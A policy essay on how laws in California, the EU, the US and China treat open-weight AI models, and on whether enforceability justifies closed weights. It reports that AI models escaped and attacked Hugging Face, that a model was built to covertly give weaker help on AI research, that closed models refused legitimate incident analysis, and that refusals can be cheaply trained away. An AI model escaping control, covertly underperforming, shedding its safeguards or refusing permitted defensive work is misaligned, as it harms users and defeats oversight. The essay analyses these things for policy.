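A law can attach a duty to training, releasing, hosting or using a model. The choice matters for open-weight models because their developers can test or document a model before release but can't monitor or shut down copies afterwards. California's legislators had to rewrite a proposed shutdown duty in 2024 for this reason. Most later laws require things that a developer can do by the day of release, and several exempt open models from some of those requirements.

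### California's shutdown duty

SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, concerned models that might help someone cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the weights, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

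The early text defined a full shutdown broadly enough to include copies and altered versions. Critics read it as requiring developers to be able to shut down models on other people's computers. No developer could do that for published weights, so under this reading open release of a covered model would have become impossible. Amendments in mid-2024 limited the duty to training runs and to models that the developer controlled. A developer could then publish its weights and still comply, but the shutdown duty no longer applied to copies in circulation.

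SB 1047's treatment of altered models was harder to fix. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new model. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that the altered version did not cause or enable a catastrophe. Removing a model's refusals can cost under $200, so the original developer would have remained responsible for nearly all such changes. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted the bill among proposals to limit the distribution of open models. The bill did not ban publishing a model, but a cautious lawyer might well have advised against it, because reasonable care is hard to define for a model that strangers can retrain.

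No open-weight model of the time would have been affected. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that its size threshold ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the written safety plan (which large developers must now publish), incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the shutdown duty and the duty of care over altered versions. Developers must publish a report on each new covered model when they deploy it. The law defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify the model, so this requirement applies to open releases.

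An open developer can meet almost all the requirements of SB 53, California's main safety law for advanced AI. It can write the plan and the report before anyone downloads the model, and the plan only has to cover the security of unreleased weights. Incident reporting is the exception, because the developer may never hear about an incident on a private machine. A larger gap is that the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed that threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The law therefore probably does not cover most of the leading open-weight models.

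### Europe's exemption and where it stops

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers who place a general-purpose model on the European market, and publishing the weights counts as doing so. Developers normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

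Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, an open-weight model does not qualify if its licence restricts commercial use or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. Llama's and Kimi K3's licences contain such terms, but the MIT licence that DeepSeek uses does not.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, low enough that the largest Chinese open-weight models exceed it. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Testing before release works as well for an open model as for a closed one, but protecting the weights from theft has no purpose once anyone can download them.

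Özcan and colleagues note that a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, separate from the one on marking, acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open-weight models. The code encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider, with duties limited to the modification. Under the guidelines, this usually happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, by a common rule of thumb. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is about 2.1 × 10^24. Training the same model to stop refusing, with 100 examples of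 1,000 tokens each, takes about 4.2 × 10^16 operations, or one fifty-millionth of the threshold.

The guidelines spare the many small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, as intended, but they also spare practically everyone who removes safeguards. The owner of the imaginary chatbot Anna could train away a model's honesty without taking on any duties as a model provider. The owner would still be the provider of a *system*, and the Act requires systems that talk to people to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI. An open-source licence gives no exemption from this duty or from the marking duty in Article 50(2).

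### What European regulators can do about it

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider of open weights could take down its own download page, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

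Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, expects these powers to accomplish little against foreign developers of open models. The EU usually gets foreign companies to comply by threatening their access to European customers. A developer that gives its model away loses no sales if it ignores the EU, may have no European assets to seize, and can't stop Europeans from downloading the model elsewhere. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has refused to pay about €100 million in European privacy fines, and Cerqueira Da Costa expects a similar outcome with DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

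That is probably too pessimistic about those three. Their developers also sell access to their models, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies are increasingly looking for customers abroad, including through Amazon's cloud. A company with paying customers or a partner in Europe has business there that it could lose. The argument is much stronger for an anonymous uploader or a laboratory that sells nothing.

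Cerqueira Da Costa also complains that regulators rely on developers' own declarations and can't check them, which is only partly true of open models. A regulator can download the weights and test what the model does without asking anybody, but can't learn from the weights alone how much computing the training took or which texts went into it. The article reports that 97% of Chinese open models use permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic information about their training data. It treats this as a failure to meet the definition of open source, but the Act's exemption doesn't depend on disclosing the data. Failing to publish a summary of the training data would breach a separate duty, which applies to both open and closed models.

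### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026 the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from this list. The ban therefore applies to a company that publishes a nudification program free of charge, with all its code and weights, just as it does to one that sells subscriptions.

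The ban covers fewer people further down the supply chain. Like the marking rules, it concerns AI systems, so a person who uploads only weights may fall outside it. Supplying a system also counts as placing it on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, which might exclude a hobbyist. Nor does the Act apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so criminal law has to cover a schoolboy who runs a downloaded model at home.

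Each new supplier has a duty not to offer such a system, even if the underlying image model has long been public. An app maker can't defend itself by pointing out that Stable Diffusion has been available since 2022.

### Washington decides to watch

In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. It wanted officials to collect evidence, standardise audits and, where appropriate, require developers to undergo them. It also observed that closed models were a good guide to what open ones might soon do.

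That last idea is sensible, since officials can study a danger in a closed model before anyone can download an equivalent. Its usefulness depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that the lag was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Recent estimates are mostly between three and nine months, though they use different measures. The government also has to collect the evidence, and President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's reporting requirements for advanced AI in January 2025.

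Federal interest returned in 2026 with alarm over models that could hack. In May, Trump refused to sign the first draft of an executive order. It would have required developers to give the government 90 days to review advanced models before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order he signed on 2 June invites developers to give officials access for up to 30 days before release, and developers can decline without penalty. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic that left the company far less choice.

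Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Nothing in it is to be read as restricting open models after release.

A promise not to restrict models after release gives up little, but it is no reason to exempt open models from a review before release, which is a developer's last chance to fix them. A month's notice would also give companies time, before every attacker has a copy of the model, to repair software flaws it can find.

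The exclusion mattered less for Chinese models, which the framework was unlikely to reach anyway because it depends on developers' cooperation. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. The exclusion mainly excused American developers, such as Nvidia.

### Where the plan to include open models stands

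The White House began to reconsider almost immediately. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the day after the same August meeting that officials had told companies there that they might add open models later. A week later, WIRED reported that officials intended to add them. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), the framework would cover open models once they reached the frontier.

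The fullest summary of WIRED's reporting is in Chinese. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026) reports that the standard would be the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that the change would come in the coming months. Review would remain voluntary. Officials worried that a double standard, with only closed models able to get the government's approval, might lead businesses to avoid open models even where they were cheaper. The exemption could then hurt the developers it was supposed to help. But officials also recognised that up to 30 days of testing might slow those developers down.

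There is no public sign that the White House has made the change. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so officials could have extended it without outsiders knowing. Since then, policy has moved further towards self-regulation. On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). They promised outside evaluations and internal controls to monitor their models during training and deployment. The promise to monitor deployment suits only closed models. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks around the start of February 2027 and may return to the question of open models.

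The administration has also considered a duty for companies that use models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* carries a Reuters report from November that officials had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Such a duty would work just as well for weights that have been public for years, because the company using them can still disclose that it does. It isn't clear that the idea has much support, and customers would learn where a model came from but not whether it is safe.

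### A bill that exempts "fully open-source" models

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would require developers to disclose information about their training data, their models' intended uses and limits, and their models' performance on tests, including tests of how a model handles questions about biological weapons and cybersecurity. Donald Beyer, Michael Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026.

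Four things can bring a model under the bill: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, training that used more than 10^26 operations, or strong performance at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The performance test includes models that somebody "could easily" modify to perform that well. That wording suits open-weight models because a developer couldn't escape the duty by pointing to refusals that users can remove. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 3 million downloads a month, would fall short of the download test but might meet the performance test.

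Yet the bill exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the phrase. Read strictly, the exemption covers only models released with their code and data, so the bill would still apply to Kimi K3 and gpt-oss. If the exemption covered any downloadable model, the download threshold would be almost pointless, because most models that people download would be exempt. Courts would probably prefer the strict reading for that reason, but Congress could avoid the dispute by defining the phrase.

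Developers of open models can make all the disclosures, and most are easier to make before release than after. Under the bill, anyone who builds a covered model on another covered model has to link to the original's disclosures and report their own significant changes. The bill imposes no duties on an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy that few people download, unless the copy is capable enough to meet the security test.

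### China's filing system follows the service

China's existing registration system mostly does not cover model weights. Since 2022, companies that offer recommendation algorithms able to influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The Interim Measures of 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services that can influence public opinion and added a security assessment. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there.

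DeepSeek therefore has to file before it offers its chatbot to Chinese users, but not before it publishes the weights on Hugging Face. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on those weights must deal with the regulator itself, while an American company serving American customers doesn't have to. Publishing the weights doesn't weaken the system, because the duty applies separately to each new public service in China. Özcan and colleagues point out that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behavior.

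China's government took more interest in the weights themselves during 2026. In July, regulators and Chinese developers discussed options as drastic as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described a three-tier policy taking shape. Developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

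China's draft export controls of 16 October would require a developer to get a licence before exporting the weights of some models. According to ChinaTalk, the rule would cover any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 operations, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Reports differ on whether the model must also have been trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or public safety. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, exceed 2 trillion parameters, but no DeepSeek model does. Because developers choose how large to make a model, some may stay just below that threshold.

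The draft's duty applies to export, and developers can meet it only before they publish the weights. The drafters evidently accept this, since Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry as saying that the controls don't cover technology that is already open. That gives developers a reason to publish quickly, before the rules become final. Access through apps and programming interfaces would also remain unrestricted, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, so a developer that found the licence troublesome could sell its model abroad as a closed service.

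A less noticed registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised list is final, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the transfer. Licensing the technology abroad triggers the duty, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. If it does, China already has something close to a registration requirement for publishing the weights of powerful models.

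How restrictive the draft rules become depends on how officials apply them. The ministry has promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, which would let a company register and go ahead. If publishing a full set of weights qualifies, the rules will mainly give Beijing advance notice of releases. Otherwise they could stop the largest open models from leaving the country. CNAS sees the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights. But Webster (2026), writing before the draft in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recalled that observers had been predicting a crackdown since January 2025 while the open releases kept coming. The consultation closed on 15 November.

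### Do the reasons for exemptions cover the most capable models?

The EU exempts open models from some documentation requirements mainly because a developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture has already given regulators and customers much of the required information. This justifies a narrow exemption from paperwork but not from testing, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal whether the model can help somebody attack a power grid. The EU ends the exemption at systemic risk, which is about the right place to draw the line. H.R. 8094 draws it in the wrong place, since even a model published with all its code and data may lack the test results that the bill asks for.

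Americans who support open models usually cite innovation. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights increase competition, lower costs and free customers from dependence on a single supplier, but concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. The White House added a strategic argument in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, quote the plan as saying that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

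These are good reasons to spare a university or a start-up with a modest model. They are weaker at the frontier, where a developer has already spent heavily on training and can afford a few weeks of tests. Delay matters when a rival may publish first, but 30 days is short when open models already trail closed ones by months. If the officials quoted by WIRED are right about the double standard, leaving the best open models out of the review could lose their developers customers.

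Lawmakers are justified in dropping some duties that can't be enforced. California was right to amend SB 1047, because punishing a developer for failing to shut down copies it couldn't reach would have been pointless. But because developers can't reach those copies, their duties before release matter more. Özcan and colleagues draw the same conclusion and propose that developers open a model only once there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They observe that one company can currently release a model with hardly any evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to publish.

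A better argument for exempting the most capable models is that the rules would bind only some of their developers. If American developers wait for a review while a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model without one, the public faces the same danger and the American developers fall behind. This is a serious objection to forbidding a release, particularly when an equivalent model is already available, but a much weaker objection to testing. Hospitals, banks and software companies would learn from the test results what capabilities attackers are about to get, whichever country's model the attackers use.

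## Is enforceability a good reason to keep models closed?

Closed weights make some norms easier to enforce, but that alone doesn't show that a model should stay closed. Someone also has to enforce the norm, and it has to be worth enforcing. Public debate in the summer of 2026 often failed to separate these points. It began in July, when Kimi K3 appeared and American officials reportedly considered stopping companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

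### The case for openness

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, against "premature restrictions" on open models. Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day, and by 3 August there were more than 270. Google and OpenAI, which keep their most capable models closed, signed it within days.

The letter argues for open models on security as well as economic grounds. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. Competition also matters for security, because if a country relies on a few closed models, losing any one of them can cause widespread disruption. The suspension of Fable 5 in June, which cut off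 every customer at once, supports that last claim.

The claim that broad access helps defenders is weaker outside software. In its reply, Anthropic argued that such access may help attackers at least as much. A capable model might let somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence such as a vaccine would take years. By contrast, a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

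Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary code, even with the weights and good documentation. Public weights still help researchers. Rager and colleagues needed them to discover that censorship returned in a compressed copy of R1 1776. But finding a fault in an open model doesn't fix the copies that other people already have.

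### Testing instead of a ban

Anthropic was the only leading closed developer that didn't sign. In the company's reply, published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American developers from competition but would do nothing about criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses.

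Amodei also stressed that guardrails are hard to apply to open weights and that release is permanent. He therefore wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether an open model was too dangerous, so nobody would have to assume this in advance. They would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

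Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics suspected a commercial motive, including David Sacks, a White House adviser, who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) writes that instead of banning open-weight models, the company just wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Besides testing, Amodei had asked for tighter controls on chips sent to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Chinese developers of open models depend on both the chips and distillation. Masnick regards distillation as a form of learning and considers the complaint hypocritical from a company that paid authors a large settlement over pirated books.

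Amodei answered that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". On this account, the objection to distillation is that it helps an authoritarian state catch up, whether or not anyone publishes the resulting weights.

Outsiders can't verify a motive, and the letter's signatories have interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many other signatories sell hosting or build products on those models. Examining what the proposed tests would do is more useful than debating motives.

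A test that applies equally to open and closed models could still give them very different results. Anthropic can sell Fable 5 to the public because filters block its most dangerous uses. If the company wanted to publish the weights, an accurate test would have to measure the model without those filters. The results would differ because the open model really would be more dangerous. But mandatory testing could rule out open release for the most capable models, unless developers learn to remove dangerous abilities first. Amodei mentions GRAM, the method for deleting a subject from a model, as one promising way to do that.

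### Releasing models by degrees

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, brought together experts from AI companies, universities and campaign groups to look for common ground. One of them was Lessig, whose argument about open code anticipated this debate by 25 years. In their statement, Bateman and colleagues agreed that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and that most public releases were not known to have done more harm than good. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have, though they called this judgement tentative.

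They recommended "precautionary friction" for a small number of models, mostly future ones. A developer might release such a model in stages, or give outsiders limited access for particular purposes.

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose tiers of access to put their demand for evidence of safety into practice. Most models could stay fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them its weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds.

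Letting approved researchers download the weights is the weak point, because a single leak makes them public, as happened with Meta's original Llama. A sandbox avoids this risk only because it keeps the weights closed.

Graded release also requires rival developers to adopt similar limits. Özcan and colleagues give an example that counts against any voluntary version of their plan. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At about the same time, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks, though the report acknowledges that those benchmarks didn't measure the danger Anthropic had warned about. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may never be safe enough to publish, which would leave most of the world without them.

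### What an open model adds to existing dangers

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that a model should be judged by its marginal risk rather than its total danger. Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, examines the existing defences, and presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add. The analyst then considers how hard it would be to defend against this marginal risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk to be low in some cases, but concluded that there was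 too little research to measure it properly for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier studies had often disagreed because they covered different steps.

The method still makes sense in 2026, but its reassuring results from 2024 don't apply to the latest models. For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

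Kimi K3's marginal risk therefore depends heavily on what it is compared with. It added only modestly to the risk from GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. It gave attackers no ability that the best closed models lacked, but it came without their filters. Compared with a search engine, it added a great deal. It once completed a simulated corporate break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours, although the network had no active defenders. Bateman and colleagues had already identified the choice of baseline as an open problem.

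Price should count too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The evidence on chemistry and biology is more limited. In a trial described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, seven chemists with doctorates worked with an early version of Mythos 5 that had no safety restrictions, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model gave significant help beyond what the internet provided. This is the right kind of comparison, but ten people are too few to show how large the effect is, and the resulting plans still faced practical obstacles that the model couldn't overcome. The trial didn't include an open-weight model, but a downloadable model may reach the same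 level within months.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made at release can't settle how much harm a model will do after others retrain it. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond the risk from closed models.

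Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, applies the same reasoning to government restrictions in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than send people to another country for an equivalent. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he expected that one eventually would.

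### Rules that users can't see

A developer that keeps a model closed to enforce norms usually also chooses those norms. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, one of the norms was hidden from the people it affected. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, in which Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips.

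Unlike the filters for hacking and biology, the hidden safeguard let Fable 5 itself answer and did not notify the user. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it worked, or use a version with slightly different weights. It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) and some other accounts describe this as a hidden safeguard against distillation. But the original system card lists distillation among the subjects whose safeguards users could see.

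Researchers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the suspicion that companies hype safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

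Anthropic apologised, and on 11 June it revised the system card to describe a visible safeguard. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be told. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the first version, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. Secrecy made the rule easier to enforce, but it also kept users from objecting to a decision or correcting a mistake.

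Nobody could do this to a person running a downloaded model, because that person controls the software around it. A developer could still train a hidden rule into the weights before publishing them, but couldn't add one later or apply it only to certain customers.

The norm was also open to dispute. Anthropic says it worries about accelerating rivals whose safeguards may be weaker, which is a legitimate safety concern. But the rule would also have slowed its competitors, and Anthropic alone judged how far it served safety and how far it served commercial advantage.

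### Rules that users can't adjust

A visible and well-meant rule can still be wrong for a particular user. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. They first turned to closed models, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models refused much of the work.

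Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the logs also never left its systems.

Hugging Face said that this was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advised other companies to prepare a model they can run themselves. Both positions seem right. A rule against analysing attack code will sometimes mostly hinder attackers and sometimes mostly hinder defenders, because the filter checks only the code, not who submitted it. With GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could make its own exception, but a criminal could do the same.

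Closed developers can reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. But an organisation that hasn't been approved when it discovers an intrusion can't wait for an application to go through.

The attackers in this case were also closed models. According to Reuters reporting that Forlini cites, OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July, days after the attack had ended. OpenAI could have stopped its models at any time, but it didn't know it needed to.

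### Can it be enforced, by whom, and should it be?

Anthropic's limit on AI research shows why whether a rule can be enforced and whether it should be are separate questions. Anthropic could enforce the limit because the weights were closed. It wrote the limit, applied it and decided when it had been broken. Whether anyone should enforce such a limit depends on considerations of research and competition, not on who controls the weights.

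A company's ability to enforce a norm does not show that the norm deserves enforcement, though supporters of closed models sometimes argue as if it did. Their opponents can also go wrong by concluding from one company's faults that nobody should restrict a dangerous model. A person can consistently want strict limits on help with biological weapons, distrust Anthropic as the judge of who may do AI research, and prefer that a public authority test both open and closed models.

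To enforce norms, Buytaert suggests giving each duty to whoever controls the relevant choice. Developers would answer for testing and release, download sites for the origin and integrity of files, product makers for what an agent may do, and users for deliberate misuse. The comparison is with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its licence to serve alcohol. Buytaert's approach works well where each party is known, but much less well for someone who runs an altered model at home.

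Bateman and colleagues say that release decisions are partly value judgements, and the same is true of decisions about whether to enforce a norm. They ask that release decisions at least be consistent, well reasoned and openly explained, and that they consider more than profit. Neither the unpublished order against Fable 5 nor the model's hidden safeguard met that standard. A developer that wants people to accept closed weights so that it can enforce norms should publish its rules, tell users when it has applied one, and give them a quick way to challenge it.

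Even then, closed weights mostly provide time. AISI says that while open models lag behind in hacking, defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. The Stimson Center replies that efforts to restrict access divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems, and notes that the White House proposed cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027. Both points can be true, because the delay is useful only if someone uses it to repair those systems.

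Enforceability is a good reason to keep a model closed for a while if tests show that its release would make mass harm much easier, but it is a poor reason to close models in general. For example, keeping next year's best model closed would do almost nothing about the imaginary chatbot Anna, which can already pass for human using weights that anyone can download.
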